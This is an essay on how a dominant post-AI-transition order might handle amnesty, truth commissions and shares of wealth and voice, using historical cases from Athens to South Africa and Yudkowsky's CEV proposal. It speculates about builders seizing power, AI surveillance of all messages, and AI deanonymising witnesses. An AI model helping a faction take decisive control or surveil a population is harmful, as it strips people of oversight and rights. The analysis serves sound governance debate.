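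Many people who had fought for the Thirty did not trust these promises. According to Aristotle's *Athenian Constitution*, a large number planned to leave but put off registering until the last moment. Archinus, a democratic leader, closed the register early to keep them in the city. When one of the returned exiles began to bring up old wrongs, Archinus persuaded the council to execute him without a trial, and Aristotle says that nobody broke the agreement afterwards. The amnesty therefore rested partly on killing a man who may have had a good complaint. Archinus later introduced a gentler way to enforce it. A defendant could object that a lawsuit broke the agreement, and whoever lost that argument paid a penalty.

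The peace with Eleusis lasted only until 401, when the Athenians heard that the men there were hiring mercenaries. They marched out, killed the generals who came to negotiate, and then offered the others the same oath. The settlement held better inside Athens, where the democracy survived for another 80 years. People still raised the past when someone sought office, as they did with Philon. Some historians suspect that Socrates died in 399 partly because he had taught Critias, the leader of the Thirty, though his accusers could not put this in the charge. Historians still disagree about how much the oath covered. Some think it banned all prosecutions for what had happened under the Thirty, while others think it only closed the disputes that the agreement had settled.

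Rubinstein (2013) quotes a litigant who praised two powerful democrats for not suing the men who had listed their property for confiscation. Both could afford to be generous, but Rubinstein thinks that many other exiles, especially the poorer ones, had to accept painful losses with no legal remedy. The agreement had said that each side would settle its own debts, but the city repaid the money that the Thirty had borrowed from Sparta to fight the exiles, so the exiles helped to pay for the war against them.

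The Athenian democrats had a strong practical reason to be lenient because a Spartan army was nearby. A new order with no rivals would lack that reason. Athens is therefore better evidence that such a settlement can work than that an all-powerful winner would offer one.

### England's list of names

Charles II returned to England in May 1660, eleven years after his father's execution. The *Indemnity and Oblivion Act 1660* pardoned nearly everything people had done under the authority of either side since the late 1630s, including killings. It excluded 49 named people for their part in the execution, along with the two unidentified men who had stood disguised on the scaffold. Nineteen of the 49 had given themselves up, and the Act suspended any death sentence against them until Parliament passed a further law. Seven other men faced penalties short of death. Another 18 would lose their pardon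 if they took public office again.

Thirteen of the people blamed for the king's death were executed by the end of 1662, a small number after a civil war that had probably killed well over 100,000 people. Listing the people to be punished by name has the advantage of letting everyone else stop worrying, whereas categories such as "collaborator" or "saboteur" leave people wondering for years whether they qualify.

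But politicians drew up the list by haggling, and they weighed how dangerous a man was as well as how guilty. Sir Henry Vane had taken no part in Charles I's trial, but the Act excepted him. Both houses asked Charles II to spare his life if a court convicted him. Charles agreed, then decided that Vane was "too dangerous a man to let live", and had him beheaded in 1662. A new order would repeat this if it listed its most talented opponents instead of its worst offenders.

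The Act also tried to enforce forgetting. For three years, a gentleman who maliciously used words that revived the memory of the quarrel owed the person he insulted £10, and anyone of lower rank owed 40 shillings. In 1660 this rule could reach only people whom someone overheard and chose to sue. If AI systems read everyone's messages, a similar rule could silence a whole population, including people who want to know how a relative died.

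Royalists complained that the king had given indemnity to his enemies and oblivion to his friends. The Crown and the Church got their lands back automatically, according to the *Act of Indemnity of 1660*, but the law was less favourable to Royalists whose land Parliament had taken and sold. Royalists who had sold land themselves to pay Parliament's fines generally had no remedy. The Act did not pardon Catholic priests or those who had plotted the Irish rebellion of 1641.

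### What freed people paid after 1865

In January 1865 General William Sherman set aside land along the coast of South Carolina, Georgia and Florida for people freed from slavery, and about 40,000 of them settled there. That May, President Andrew Johnson began pardoning former Confederates. The pardons restored their property, except for slaves, and by autumn the government was giving the planters their land back. On Edisto Island, General Oliver Howard asked the settlers to forgive the former owners. A committee of freedmen replied that Howard had lost only an arm in the war and might be able to forgive them, but that it was harder for one of the freedmen to forgive the man who had tied him to a tree and whipped him, and who was now trying to keep him from getting land.

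Johnson's amnesty is the clearest case of one group showing mercy while another bears the loss. The freed people lost their farms, while Johnson gave up almost nothing.

The effect of letting former Confederates back into office is harder to measure. The Fourteenth Amendment, in force from July 1868, barred from state and federal office anyone who had sworn as an official to support the Constitution and had then joined or helped the rebellion. Free (2025), in *Insurrection and "Political Disabilities"*, describes its purpose as keeping disloyal former Confederates from controlling the governments of the South. Congress could lift the ban by a two-thirds vote of both houses. It did so for many individuals, and then, on May 22, 1872, for almost everyone. Econlib's *Amnesty* lists those who remained barred: men who had sat in Congress just before or early in the war, officers of the courts,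 army and navy, heads of departments, and foreign ministers. There were probably about 500 of them. Alexander Stephens, the Confederacy's vice-president, was not among them and returned to Congress in 1873.

Senator Charles Sumner had tried to tie the amnesty to a law guaranteeing black citizens equal treatment on trains, in schools and on juries by putting both in one bill. In February 1872 the Senate added his proposal by a single vote, but the combined bill then fell short of the two-thirds majority it needed. In May, Joseph Rainey, a congressman born in slavery, told the House that his constituents did not want to keep the ban, and asked for the civil rights bill in return. Congress passed the amnesty without it. A weaker civil rights law followed in 1875, and the Supreme Court struck down most of it in 1883.

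Meanwhile, freed people in the South faced organised terror. W. W. Norton's *The Overthrow of Reconstruction* reports that white rioters murdered about thirty black people in Meridian, Mississippi, in 1871, and that by one historian's count attackers destroyed more than 600 black schools. The worst massacre took place at Colfax, Louisiana, eleven months after the amnesty. 64 Parishes' *Colfax Massacre* puts the death toll at 60 to 150, with all but three of the dead black. The Supreme Court later threw out the few convictions.

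The 1872 Act can't explain all of this, because the killings at Meridian came before it. Most of the killers had probably never held an office that required an oath, so the ban on holding office had never applied to them, and it had not stopped anyone from voting. The ban had kept many experienced politicians out of government, and lifting it helped them retake the Southern states. But the withdrawal of federal protection probably mattered more. In 1871 President Ulysses Grant had sent troops into South Carolina and arrested hundreds of members of the Ku Klux Klan, and the Klan there collapsed. The government could have kept doing that while forgiving everyone for the war, but Northern voters lost interest.

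So the return of property harmed freed people directly, and the return of office harmed them to an extent that nobody can measure. The government's failure to stop new crimes harmed them most. An AI order that forgave its armed opponents should therefore identify the people they had threatened. If they had attacked the staff of local data centers, for instance, the order would owe those workers protection after the amnesty took effect.

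### What international law allows

Article 6(5) of Additional Protocol II, a 1977 treaty on civil wars, calls on governments to try to grant "the broadest possible amnesty" when the fighting ends. Unlike soldiers in a war between states, rebels in a civil war can be charged with treason or murder just for taking part, and the article encourages governments to drop those charges. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which oversees the laws of war, says the article was never meant to cover war crimes. It would apply to opponents of AI only if they had fought in an armed conflict, and a single act of sabotage would not count as one.

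Three rulings limit amnesties for grave abuses. The first concerned an army death squad that shot dead 15 people at a party in the Barrios Altos district of Lima in 1991. In 1995, when a judge began to investigate, President Alberto Fujimori's supporters in Congress rushed through an amnesty for soldiers and police. The judge refused to apply it, so they passed a second law forbidding judges to question the first. In *Barrios Altos v. Peru* (2001), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that states may not use amnesties to prevent the investigation and punishment of serious violations such as torture, summary execution and forced disappearance. It condemned self-amnesties in particular and declared that Peru's two amnesty laws had no legal effect. A Peruvian court convicted Fujimori of the killings in 2009.

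Uruguay's case was harder, because its amnesty had democratic support. In 1985 parliament freed political prisoners, among them José Mujica, a former guerrilla who became president 25 years later. In 1986 it protected soldiers and police from prosecution. Voters upheld the second law in a 1989 referendum, and a 2009 referendum to annul it failed. *Gelman v. Uruguay* (2011) concerned a pregnant woman whom agents of the dictatorship had abducted in 1976. She disappeared after giving birth, and a policeman's family raised her daughter. The court held that popular approval could not make the amnesty valid, because a majority may not vote away the basic rights of individuals. The Argentine legal theorist Roberto Gargarella objected that the judges had treated a law that citizens debated and voted on much like one that a dictator gave himself. His complaint about respect for voters is fair, but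 very few of those voters had lost a parent to the dictatorship, and the claim they were giving up belonged mainly to the people who had.

The European Court of Human Rights was more cautious in *Marguš v. Croatia* (2014). A Croatian commander had killed civilians in 1991 and benefited from a general amnesty, but Croatian courts later convicted him of war crimes. The European Court rejected his complaint that the state had tried him twice. It saw a growing tendency in international law to treat amnesties for grave abuses as unacceptable, but left open whether one might be valid if it came with a reconciliation process or compensation for the victims.

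Governments still pass such laws. In August 2025 Peru's president, Dina Boluarte, signed an amnesty for soldiers, police and village militiamen accused of crimes in the conflict of 1980–2000. It also covered those over 70 who had already been convicted. The Inter-American Court had told Peru to halt the bill. Under the 2001 ruling Peruvian judges ought to disregard the law, so its effect depends largely on whether they do. *Crumbling Safe Havens* (2026), an article on why amnesties for mass atrocities persist, points to rebel groups' growing risk of international prosecution. A commander who can no longer retire safely abroad has more reason to demand immunity at home.

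### Whether amnesties keep the peace

Victims might accept the loss of a trial more readily if it prevented another war. Dancy's *Deals with the Devil?* (2018) tests this on all the amnesties that governments have enacted in connection with internal wars since 1946. Dancy sorts them by timing, by whether they were part of a peace agreement, and by which crimes they covered. He also tries to correct for the fact that governments do not grant amnesties at random. He has three main findings:

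- Only amnesties that governments passed after the fighting had ended helped to resolve civil wars.
- Amnesties worked better as part of a peace agreement.
- Amnesties that gave immunity for serious human rights violations had no observable effect on peace.

FriEnt, a German working group on peace and development, suggests a reason for the last finding in its summary of this research. Wars restart mostly because former enemies do not trust each other to keep a deal, and a blanket amnesty adds to this distrust by showing future rebels that extreme violence will go unpunished. The most effective amnesties cover taking up arms against the state but not atrocities.

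The first two findings are weaker evidence for amnesties than they seem. Once fighting has stopped, peace may be easier to keep with or without an amnesty. Peace agreements usually also include terms on disarmament and sharing power, and an amnesty in one may only be a sign that both sides were serious. The third finding shows only that any benefit from forgiving atrocities was too small or too variable to detect, not that forgiving them causes wars. Still, there is little evidence for excusing atrocities for the sake of peace. The later research that found no effect of amnesties on renewed fighting is another reason for caution. All of these studies are about people who could go back to war, which the opponents of a dominant AI order could not do.

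### Two invented decrees

Suppose the builders come to power in 2035 and issue this decree: "No court shall try anyone for an offence committed before January 1, 2035 to stop or slow AI development, unless the offence killed or seriously injured someone."

This is a limited amnesty for the other side. The engineer who destroyed three months of training would go free, and the builders are entitled to forgive that loss because it was their own. The man who killed an engineer would still face trial. But the amnesty also forgives a wrong done to a shopkeeper whose freezers failed when saboteurs cut a power line, so the new order should either let her sue or pay her itself.

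The decree should also state that lawful opposition was never an offence, or the campaigner who won a referendum will seem to have needed forgiveness. It should not require an apology, which would probably deter people, as Ford's conditions did. The cut-off date should fall before the announcement, so that nobody can commit sabotage knowing it will be forgiven.

The second decree has the same wording, except that it protects offences committed "in order to develop AI" and omits the exception for death and injury. An executive who lawfully risked everyone's lives gains nothing from it, because the rule against retroactive punishment already protects her from prison. The decree instead benefits the executive who hid a failed safety test before patients died, and any official who had a troublesome journalist killed. They would be forgiving themselves, and the victims' families would lose the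 chance to see them prosecuted.

The official's immunity would fail under *Barrios Altos* if he had acted in a country that accepts the Inter-American Court's authority. Neither the United States nor any country outside the Americas does, so the ruling would not bind most of today's leading AI developers. The hidden test is a harder legal problem because fraud that leads to deaths is not on the court's list of grave violations, and none of the three rulings clearly forbids an amnesty for it. The objection that nobody should judge their own case still applies.

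A dominant company could get much the same result as an amnesty law by making customers give up all past claims against it before they use its medical AI. Courts often refuse to enforce a waiver of liability for deliberate or grossly negligent harm, but a customer who needs treatment next week may sign anyway and never learn that a court might not enforce it.

The builders might also merge the two decrees into one that covers "all offences connected with AI", which would sound even-handed. Pinochet's government did something like this in 1978, with an amnesty that released some opponents but mainly protected its own soldiers. Uruguay's two separate laws at least let people judge each on its merits. If the builders want an amnesty for themselves, they could ask a legislature they do not control to grant it, and accept the same exception for death and serious injury that they imposed on the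 saboteurs.

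## Truth commissions and what they achieve

An amnesty often deprives victims of information as well as a trial, because nobody has to explain in court what happened. After apartheid, South Africa tried to avoid this by granting amnesty only to people who confessed in full to a truth commission. A new order could make the same offer to saboteurs and to builders who had broken the law.

### What a commission can do that a court can't

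A criminal court has to decide whether one person committed one crime. If the evidence falls short, the court acquits, and the victim's family may never learn who was responsible. Truth commissioners can't send anyone to prison, but they can settle for what probably happened, look for patterns across thousands of cases, and question people who broke no law, such as newspaper editors and company directors. They can also let victims talk at length, where a judge might cut them short.

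A truth commission would suit a dispute over AI, in which most of the conduct was lawful. If an executive lawfully took a 10% risk of killing everyone, for example, no court could try her, but a commission could ask her in public why she did it.

How much commissioners find out, and what comes of it, depends largely on their legal powers:

| Power | What it adds | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | People have to testify and hand over records | Chile's commission of 1990–91 lacked this power, and the armed forces told it very little |
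| Naming individuals | The public learns who was responsible | El Salvador's commission named more than 40 people in 1993, and parliament passed an amnesty five days later |
| Reparations | Victims receive money or services | South Africa's commission could only recommend them. It proposed roughly 20,000 rand a year for six years, and the government paid 30,000 rand once |
| Amnesty | Wrongdoers have a reason to come forward | South Africa's commission granted amnesties itself, which is very rare |

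The power to subpoena would probably matter most for a truth commission on AI, since companies hold most of the evidence. Publicly naming people is the riskiest power, because it can ruin those who never had a trial. In 1997 South Africa's appeal court ruled that the country's truth commission had to give people fair notice before witnesses accused them in public.

### Amnesty in exchange for the truth

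South Africa's parliament created its Truth and Reconciliation Commission by a law of 1995, and Archbishop Desmond Tutu chaired it. A committee led by judges decided on amnesties one case at a time:

1. Application: a person applied in writing by September 30, 1997, for specific acts committed between March 1960 and May 1994.
2. Full disclosure: he had to reveal all the relevant facts.
3. Political motive: he had to have acted for the state or a known political organisation, and not for personal gain or out of spite.
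4. Proportionality: the committee compared the act with the political aim behind it, and considered who the victims were and whether he had followed orders.
5. Hearing: for killings, torture and other grave abuses, there was a public hearing, at which victims or their families could oppose him. The committee could decide lesser cases on paper.
6. Decision: if he succeeded, nobody could prosecute or sue him for the act. If he failed, prosecutors could still charge him, though they generally could not use what he had told the commission.

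Applicants for amnesty did not have to apologise. Fry (2022), in *Legal Realism and Transitional Justice from an Historical Perspective*, describes this as the accepted legal doctrine. The committee granted amnesty to four men who had killed Amy Biehl, an American student, in 1993, and her parents did not oppose it. It refused amnesty to the two men responsible for murdering the communist leader Chris Hani, partly because it did not believe they had acted for their party or told the whole truth.

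About 7,100 people applied for amnesty. A review of a book on the commission, *Overcoming Apartheid* (2006), puts the number who received it at 850, while some later counts are above 1,100. On either count, the committee refused most applicants. Many of those refused were ordinary prisoners whose crimes had no political motive. Only about 300 applicants came from the old state's security forces.

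The offer of amnesty appealed mainly to people who feared a trial. Suppose a policeman would get 15 years if convicted, but puts the chance of conviction at 2%. Confessing saves him less than four months in prison on average, and he has to admit to murder in front of his neighbours. If the chance is 50%, confessing saves him seven and a half years. In 1996, several policemen applied while a court was trying Eugene de Kock, who had commanded a police death squad. That October, another court acquitted Magnus Malan, a former defence minister, which left senior army officers with much less reason to come forward.

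If a new order's AI systems could recover deleted messages, convictions would be more likely, so more people would probably confess. The new order would also need their confessions less, although no search can recover an unrecorded conversation.

Some victims objected to the exchange. AZAPO, a black political movement, and relatives of murdered activists, including Steve Biko's family, argued that the law took away their constitutional right to have a court settle their disputes. The Constitutional Court ruled against them in *AZAPO v. President of the Republic of South Africa* (1996). The judges accepted that the law took a great deal from the families, but the interim constitution had promised an amnesty. They reasoned that wrongdoers would hide the truth unless they gained by telling it, and that without an amnesty the old rulers might never have agreed to a democratic transition. A dominant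 AI order could take power without its opponents' agreement, so the second reason would not apply to it, but the first would still apply to any secret that investigators could not uncover by themselves.

### The people who did not confess

South Africa's exchange of amnesty for confession was fair to those who confessed only if the state prosecuted those who did not. The truth commission gave prosecutors about 300 cases, but they took very few to court. In 1999 its amnesty committee refused amnesty to six former policemen over the deaths of the Cradock Four, activists whom the security police murdered in 1985. None of the six stood trial, and all have since died.

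In 2025, after victims' families sued, President Cyril Ramaphosa appointed a retired judge, Sisi Khampepe, to find out whether politicians had blocked these prosecutions. Her inquiry can compel witnesses and documents and search premises with a warrant, according to Daily Maverick's *Khampepe Commission Connects Old Political Interference to Today's Criminal Justice Crisis* (2026). Two former presidents, Thabo Mbeki and Jacob Zuma, tried to have her removed, but the Constitutional Court dismissed their application on August 31 (Thamm, *Ex-presidents fail in bid to remove Sisi Khampepe*, 2026).

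The evidence conflicts on whether politicians blocked the prosecutions. Lukhanyo Calata, whose father was one of the Cradock Four, told the inquiry that John Jeffery, a deputy justice minister, had said in 2017 that the lack of prosecutions was part of a "negotiated settlement". Jeffery denied claiming that the governing African National Congress (ANC) had made such compromises (allAfrica, *'No Political Decision' to Halt Apartheid Prosecutions*, 2026). Former justice minister Brigitte Mabandla denied telling a senior prosecutor to stop the prosecutions (Thamm, *Former justice minister Brigitte Mabandla denies instruction to halt post-TRC prosecutions*, 2026). Mbeki also denied interfering and blamed the prosecuting authority (Sokutu, *‘THE NPA SHOULD TAKE FULL RESPONSIBILITY FOR FAILING TRC VICTIMS AND FAMILIES’*, 2026). Khampepe's report is due on December 18, 2026 (Diarra, *Khampepe Commission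 Tests South Africa's Rule of Law*, 2026).

In South Africa, a murderer who kept quiet usually did at least as well as one who confessed. A new order that copied South Africa's offer of amnesty in exchange for confession would need prosecutors whom its leaders could not call off. Otherwise, people would learn to ignore the next such offer.

### Whether truth reconciled South Africans

The American political scientist James Gibson tried to measure what the commission had achieved. In 2000 and 2001 his team interviewed 3,727 South Africans face to face, with a response rate of about 87%. *Overcoming Apartheid*, his book for the Russell Sage Foundation, reports that out of five claims about the past that matched the commission's view, black respondents accepted 3.2 on average and white respondents 2.8. The gap was widest on the claim that apartheid was a crime against humanity, which 94% of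 black and 73% of white respondents accepted. About three-quarters of both groups agreed that people on both sides had done unforgivable things.

Gibson also asked nine questions about people of another race, such as whether they were untrustworthy, and scored the answers from −9 (hostile) to 9 (reconciled). The expected score for a white respondent who accepted none of the five claims was about −4, and it rose by nearly two points with each claim accepted. Among black respondents, the number of claims accepted was unrelated to the score. Gibson suggests that the commission told many of them what they already knew.

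People who already liked their black neighbours may have found the truth about apartheid easier to accept, but Gibson examined this separately and concluded that accepting the truth mostly led to reconciliation, rather than the reverse. It is less clear that the commission taught people the truth. White respondents who knew more about its work were only slightly more likely to accept its account (a correlation of 0.12), and among black respondents knowing more made almost no difference.

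The commission may have had the most to teach people who thought they had not been involved. When Gibson's interviewers asked people to choose a word for their role under apartheid, 46% of white respondents first picked "bystander" or "spectator" and 6% picked "beneficiary". Yet 77% had gained more from apartheid than they had lost, judging by their own answers about jobs, schooling and the like. Hearings on AI might likewise do more to change the minds of people who had lived comfortably off the technology without asking how companies tested it than the minds of engineers who had seen the test results.

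Gibson thinks the most important lesson of South Africa's truth commission was that both sides had done terrible things. In *Overcoming Apartheid* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2004), he argues that people who accept some of the blame find it easier to take their enemies' complaints seriously. Some black South Africans resented what they called the commission's "poisonous evenhandedness", and they had a point. A commission can judge both sides by one standard without finding them equally guilty, and one that always split the blame equally would be no more honest than one that blamed only the losers.

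### What makes an amnesty seem fair

In the same survey, Gibson ran an experiment on the fairness of amnesty, first published in *Truth, justice, and reconciliation* (Gibson 2002). Respondents heard about Phillip, an invented man who sought amnesty for a fatal bombing. Gibson varied four details of the story at random, making 16 versions, and 3,716 people judged whether the outcome was fair to the victims' families.

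| Detail | Thought it fair when the story included this | Thought it fair when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| The government compensated the families | 34.9% | 13.9% |
| The families could tell their story | 28.4% | 20.2% |
| The families received an apology | 28.5% | 20.2% |
| Phillip's own family punished him | 24.1% | 24.6% |

Compensation affected the average fairness score about three times as much as a hearing or an apology did. This overstates the difference, because people noticed compensation more reliably than the other details. Dividing each effect by how much the detail changed what people believed had happened reduces the ratio to about two and a half. Shame within Phillip's family made no difference to how fair the outcome seemed.

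Even with compensation, 63% thought the families had been treated unfairly. So a new order that offered amnesty should expect most people to dislike the amnesty, and should pay victims promptly, which South Africa did not. It would gain little by humiliating the people it forgave.

In another experiment, Gibson and Gouws found that South Africans held leaders more responsible than followers, and that noble motives did little to excuse violence. If people judged harms involving AI the same way, a saboteur who wanted to save the world and an executive who wanted to cure cancer could both expect little sympathy for deaths they caused.

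### Village ceremonies in Sierra Leone

Surveys can't show what would have happened without a commission, but researchers in Sierra Leone could randomise which communities held reconciliation ceremonies. The civil war there, from 1991 to 2002, killed more than 50,000 people, and many attackers came from their victims' villages. The national truth commission reached few people in the countryside. A local organisation called Fambul Tok ("Family Talk") therefore held ceremonies around a bonfire, where victims described what had happened to them and perpetrators asked for forgiveness. The ceremonies involved no punishment or payments.

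Cilliers, Dube and Siddiqi (2016), in *Reconciling after civil conflict increases social capital but decreases individual well-being*, studied 100 groups of villages, half of which they chose at random to receive the programme. J-PAL's *Community Reconciliation in Sierra Leone* gives the results for 2,383 people in 200 villages:

- Forgiveness: the programme offset negative feelings towards perpetrators by 30%.
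- Trust: trust in former fighters rose by 22%, though trust in the community in general did not change significantly.
- Social ties: networks of friends and helpers were 11% stronger, and more people joined parents' and women's groups.
- Mental health: 11% of people showed signs of post-traumatic stress disorder, compared with 8% in the other villages. Depression was 47% more common and anxiety 37%.

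Both the gains and the harm lasted for nearly three years. The programme also set up communal farms and women's groups, which could account for some of the gains, but Cilliers, Dube and Siddiqi (2015) argue in *Can the Wounds of War be Healed?*, an earlier version of the study, that most of the effects came from the reconciliation itself. As a possible explanation for the harm, they cite psychologists' findings that a single session of talking about a trauma does not help patients and can make them worse, because it brings back the memory without giving them time to get used to it.

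There is less evidence from national commissions. A systematic review, *The impacts of peace and conflict resolution interventions on mental health*, lists a study of 134 South Africans that compared people who had testified publicly, given a private statement, or done neither. Cilliers and colleagues cite this study as evidence that taking part did not improve mental health.

Few witnesses to an AI transition would have lived through anything like Sierra Leone's war, but some might have lost a child to a faulty medical system or survived an attack on a laboratory. Commissioners should not assume that testifying will do these witnesses good. The commission could accept written statements and pay for counselling that continues after the hearing.

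### What a commission on AI should investigate

No country has held a truth commission on an AI transition, so what follows is an inference from these cases. The commissioners would first need to establish who knew of which risks, and when. They could compare a company's internal test results with what its executives told regulators in the same week. They could ask ministers whether they had read the warnings, and a campaign group whether it had called a system deadly while knowing it was safe.

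A truth commission should also find out who was silenced. With subpoena power, it could obtain the policies and messages at issue in OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers. The law creating the commission would have to release witnesses from confidentiality agreements, or the best-informed people would stay away. Opponents can silence people too, for instance by threatening engineers until they stop speaking in public.

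Opponents warned of catastrophe, while builders warned that delay would lead to more deaths or let a more reckless rival win. Some of these warnings will turn out to be false. The claim about the rival is unusually easy to check afterwards, because commissioners could read the rival's records to see how close it was to winning. A commission should distinguish between lies, careless claims and honest forecasts that proved wrong. Because people judge decisions by how they turned out, staff could give one panel only the documents that existed when someone gave a warning, and ask it to assess the warning before it learned the result.

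A list of those harmed should include patients, workers and people whom saboteurs injured. Commissioners can't name the people who might have lived if a cure had come earlier, but they could estimate how many there were. They could also estimate the risk that the builders imposed on everyone else.

The builders would have to answer the same questions as their opponents, if only because they knew more and kept most of the records. Examining companies has some precedent. In 2018 a UN mission called Facebook a "useful instrument" for spreading hatred of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in Myanmar, as Teo (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Transitional Justice*, a report for the nonprofit Impunity Watch.

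Winners rarely welcome such scrutiny. In October 1998 the ANC, by then in government, tried and failed to get a court to stop the commission from publishing findings about the ANC's abuses during the struggle. Gibson suggests that the commission could be impartial partly because neither side had won outright and both had to go on living together. Builders with a decisive lead would not face that pressure. A commission would have a better chance of being impartial if its members, budget and access to records were settled before anyone had won.

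South Africa's amnesty rules would also produce some odd results if applied to conflicts over AI. A campaigner who won a referendum would have no offence to seek amnesty for. An executive who hid a failed safety test to protect sales would be ineligible because she acted for gain, not from a political motive. An engineer who secretly corrupted a training run out of conviction might also be ineligible, because he acted alone and not for a known organisation. A new order could fairly drop the requirement to have acted for an organisation in cases of property damage. For deaths, it should require the same disclosure from both sides and apply the same test of proportionality.

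### AI as an investigator's tool

Investigators already use AI to search archives too large for people to read. The UN body that collects evidence of crimes in Syria has hundreds of thousands of Arabic documents, many of them poor-quality images. According to Teo, the body's software groups them by stamps, letterheads and signatures, which helps investigators work out who gave orders to whom. Colombia's truth commission used AI in an exhibition to answer visitors' questions about the conflict, with answers drawn from its final report.

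The same methods could trace a safety warning through a company's email and show who opened it. But the company under investigation might have built the software doing the search. Commissioners could run the search on systems from rival developers, compare the results, and have people read a random sample of the documents that every system marked irrelevant.

Forgery is a growing danger. *Shall androids dream of genocides?* (Makhortykh, Zucker and colleagues, 2023) warned that generative AI could produce fake evidence of atrocities or alter real testimony. Teo thinks the greater danger is that people will come to distrust all evidence. An executive could then dismiss an authentic recording as a fake. Technical standards that record where a file came from and who changed it can help, but only if someone applied them when the file was made, and a leaked recording from 2026 may have no such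 history.

Collecting testimony in one place can also endanger the people who gave it. Teo describes the Kivu Security Tracker, which mapped atrocities in eastern Congo and left the personal details of 8,000 people, including some victims, open to anyone. Removing names might not protect witnesses from a new order whose advanced AI could identify an anonymous engineer from her writing style or the date of a meeting. Commissioners would have to keep some statements off any network, publish only what several witnesses could have known, and tell each witness that this might not be enough.

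## Equal shares for people who did not contribute

Even if a new order put nobody on trial and barred nobody from office, it would still have to divide its wealth and decide who has a say in the future. It might give opponents and bystanders less wealth and less say while denying that this was a punishment.

### When a smaller share is a penalty

Giving someone less is not always a punishment. An engineer who took part of her pay in an AI company's shares may end up far richer than a teacher who owned none. Nobody has penalised the teacher, because the company promised the shares in return for work and the teacher had no claim to them. But if the new order pays a dividend to everyone except the people who signed a petition, it is fining them, even if officials call it something else.

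In November 1917, during the First World War, Britain's Parliament debated a similar case (Hansard, *Clause 8*). A new electoral law was about to give millions more people the vote, and Sir George Younger proposed taking it away from conscientious objectors. One member noted that Andrew Bonar Law, the Leader of the House, had called this proposal a deterrent and a punishment. Lord Hugh Cecil objected that Parliament had offered these men an exemption and was now penalising them, without warning, for accepting it.

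Another member argued that it was only just for those who had fought for their country to have a vote, and he wanted every man over 19 who had fought to have one for life (Hansard, 1917). But Parliament could have given soldiers the vote without taking it from anyone else.

Parliament passed the ban. It lasted until five years after the official end of the war, the Home Secretary later explained (Hansard, 1945), though a man could escape it by proving he had done work of national importance. Parliament did not repeat the ban after the Second World War. By then, one member said, many of the men it had disqualified had sat in the House, some as cabinet ministers.

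Canada also rewarded one side with votes. In 1917, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Wartime Elections Act*, Robert Borden's government gave the vote to the female relatives of soldiers serving overseas and took it from many immigrants from enemy countries, hoping to gain votes in that year's election. According to Library and Archives Canada, conscientious objectors lost the vote too. Borden's party lost support among some groups for years because of the law. Rulers who can reward loyalty with votes can choose their own electorate. A new order could do this by giving extra votes to "contributors".

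### Counting everyone alive

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) contains the best-known argument for giving everyone an equal say. It proposes that a superintelligence should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were.

In "coherent extrapolated volition", volition is what a person really wants, as opposed to what they ask for. If Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, giving him box A does not help him. To extrapolate his volition, the AI works out what he would want with better information and more time to think. People's extrapolated volitions are coherent where they mostly agree, and the AI acts only where they do.

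Under this approach, unlike in a simple majority vote, a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might prevail over a weak, confused one held by 60%. Preventing something should also take less agreement than bringing it about. The result would be a starting point that people's extrapolated wishes could replace.

Nobody knows how to build this. In a later Arbital page, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky himself calls it far too hard for a first attempt at advanced AI. But his reasons for counting everyone also apply to simpler ways of sharing power.

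One reason is that programmers are ordinary people who happen to have the job, so it would be unfair to give them a larger vote than anyone else. If al-Qaeda programmers were building a superintelligence and wanted to avoid a terrible mistake, Yudkowsky would advise them to include the whole world and not just the people who shared their faith, so he thinks he should follow the same advice.

Yudkowsky also wants to remove a motive for fighting. If whoever builds advanced AI first can take a larger say, every group has a reason to race or to sabotage the leader. He imagines a man called Dennis who thinks it fair that he should own the world, but nobody else would advise the programmers to listen to Dennis. People who had to give advice without naming themselves would probably settle on counting everyone.

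People can recognise "everyone alive" as a boundary without negotiating over it. The Arbital page leaves out animals and the dead, on the grounds that living people's extrapolated wishes can add them if that would be right. It includes small children and tribes that have never heard of AI. They will live in the future the AI shapes, their relatives might object if the AI ignored them, and every exception would make the boundary harder to agree on.

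These reasons don't protect opponents and bystanders equally. Opponents can fight, so rulers who want peace have a practical reason to give them a share. A rice farmer in Bihar can't threaten anyone, and rulers who cared only about avoiding conflict could ignore him. His claim to a share depends on fairness and the simple boundary.

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016) argue in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* that people who did not contribute have a further claim to the benefits. Their example is a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but bears her share of the risk that it will kill everyone. They conclude that fairness requires giving her a share of the benefits in proportion to that risk if things go well. This doesn't show that her share should be as large as a builder's, but it does mean that the builders owe her something.

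### A veto for contributors

In 2004 Yudkowsky accepted that most people might turn out to be selfish even after reflection, and that a large majority might allow the torture of artificial minds because the voters would lose nothing by it. He refused to build rights into the system to prevent this, because he thought that would amount to taking over the world. He would allow only an off switch, perhaps controlled by a "Last Judge" who would look at the outcome and answer yes or no.

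The Arbital page develops this into a longer procedure:

1. The AI extrapolates the wishes of everyone alive. It removes any worry about the later check, so that nobody's wishes change in order to pass it.
2. It extrapolates the wishes of the people who contributed to the project, weighted by how much they contributed. They may only accept or reject the first result, not amend it. They must judge whether it is too horrible to allow, without asking whether they might get something better by refusing.
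3. If they accept, the AI carries out the first result.
4. If they reject it, the AI starts again with everyone alive, but drops those extrapolated minds, or parts of minds, that would ignore other people's wishes and welfare if they had the power to.
5. The contributors vote yes or no on this second result, and the AI carries it out if they accept.
6. If they reject that too, the AI shuts down safely and people think again.

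The fourth step has some poetic justice, because someone who thinks it acceptable to ignore others can hardly complain when others ignore him. It also applies regardless of which side anyone was on. It would exclude a builder who wanted to be emperor, and keep a campaigner who cared about other people even if she had spent years trying to stop the project.

But the second and fifth steps each let contributors block humanity's choice, while opponents and bystanders can't block it at all. Yudkowsky defends this by arguing that nobody may use the contributors' own power against them, so if they would regret building the AI, fairness does not oblige them to run it. This argument is convincing for a private project that can stop and leave the world as it was. It is weaker if the project has already made everyone dependent on it, since shutting it down would then harm people who had no vote.

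The privilege would also grow if people copied the procedure without the AI. An AI might be able to remove bargaining from an extrapolated mind, but a human committee with a veto would soon learn to demand concessions for its approval. Somebody also has to decide who contributed, and a critic who found a dangerous flaw may have done more for the result than an employee who sold subscriptions.

### Objections to equal weight

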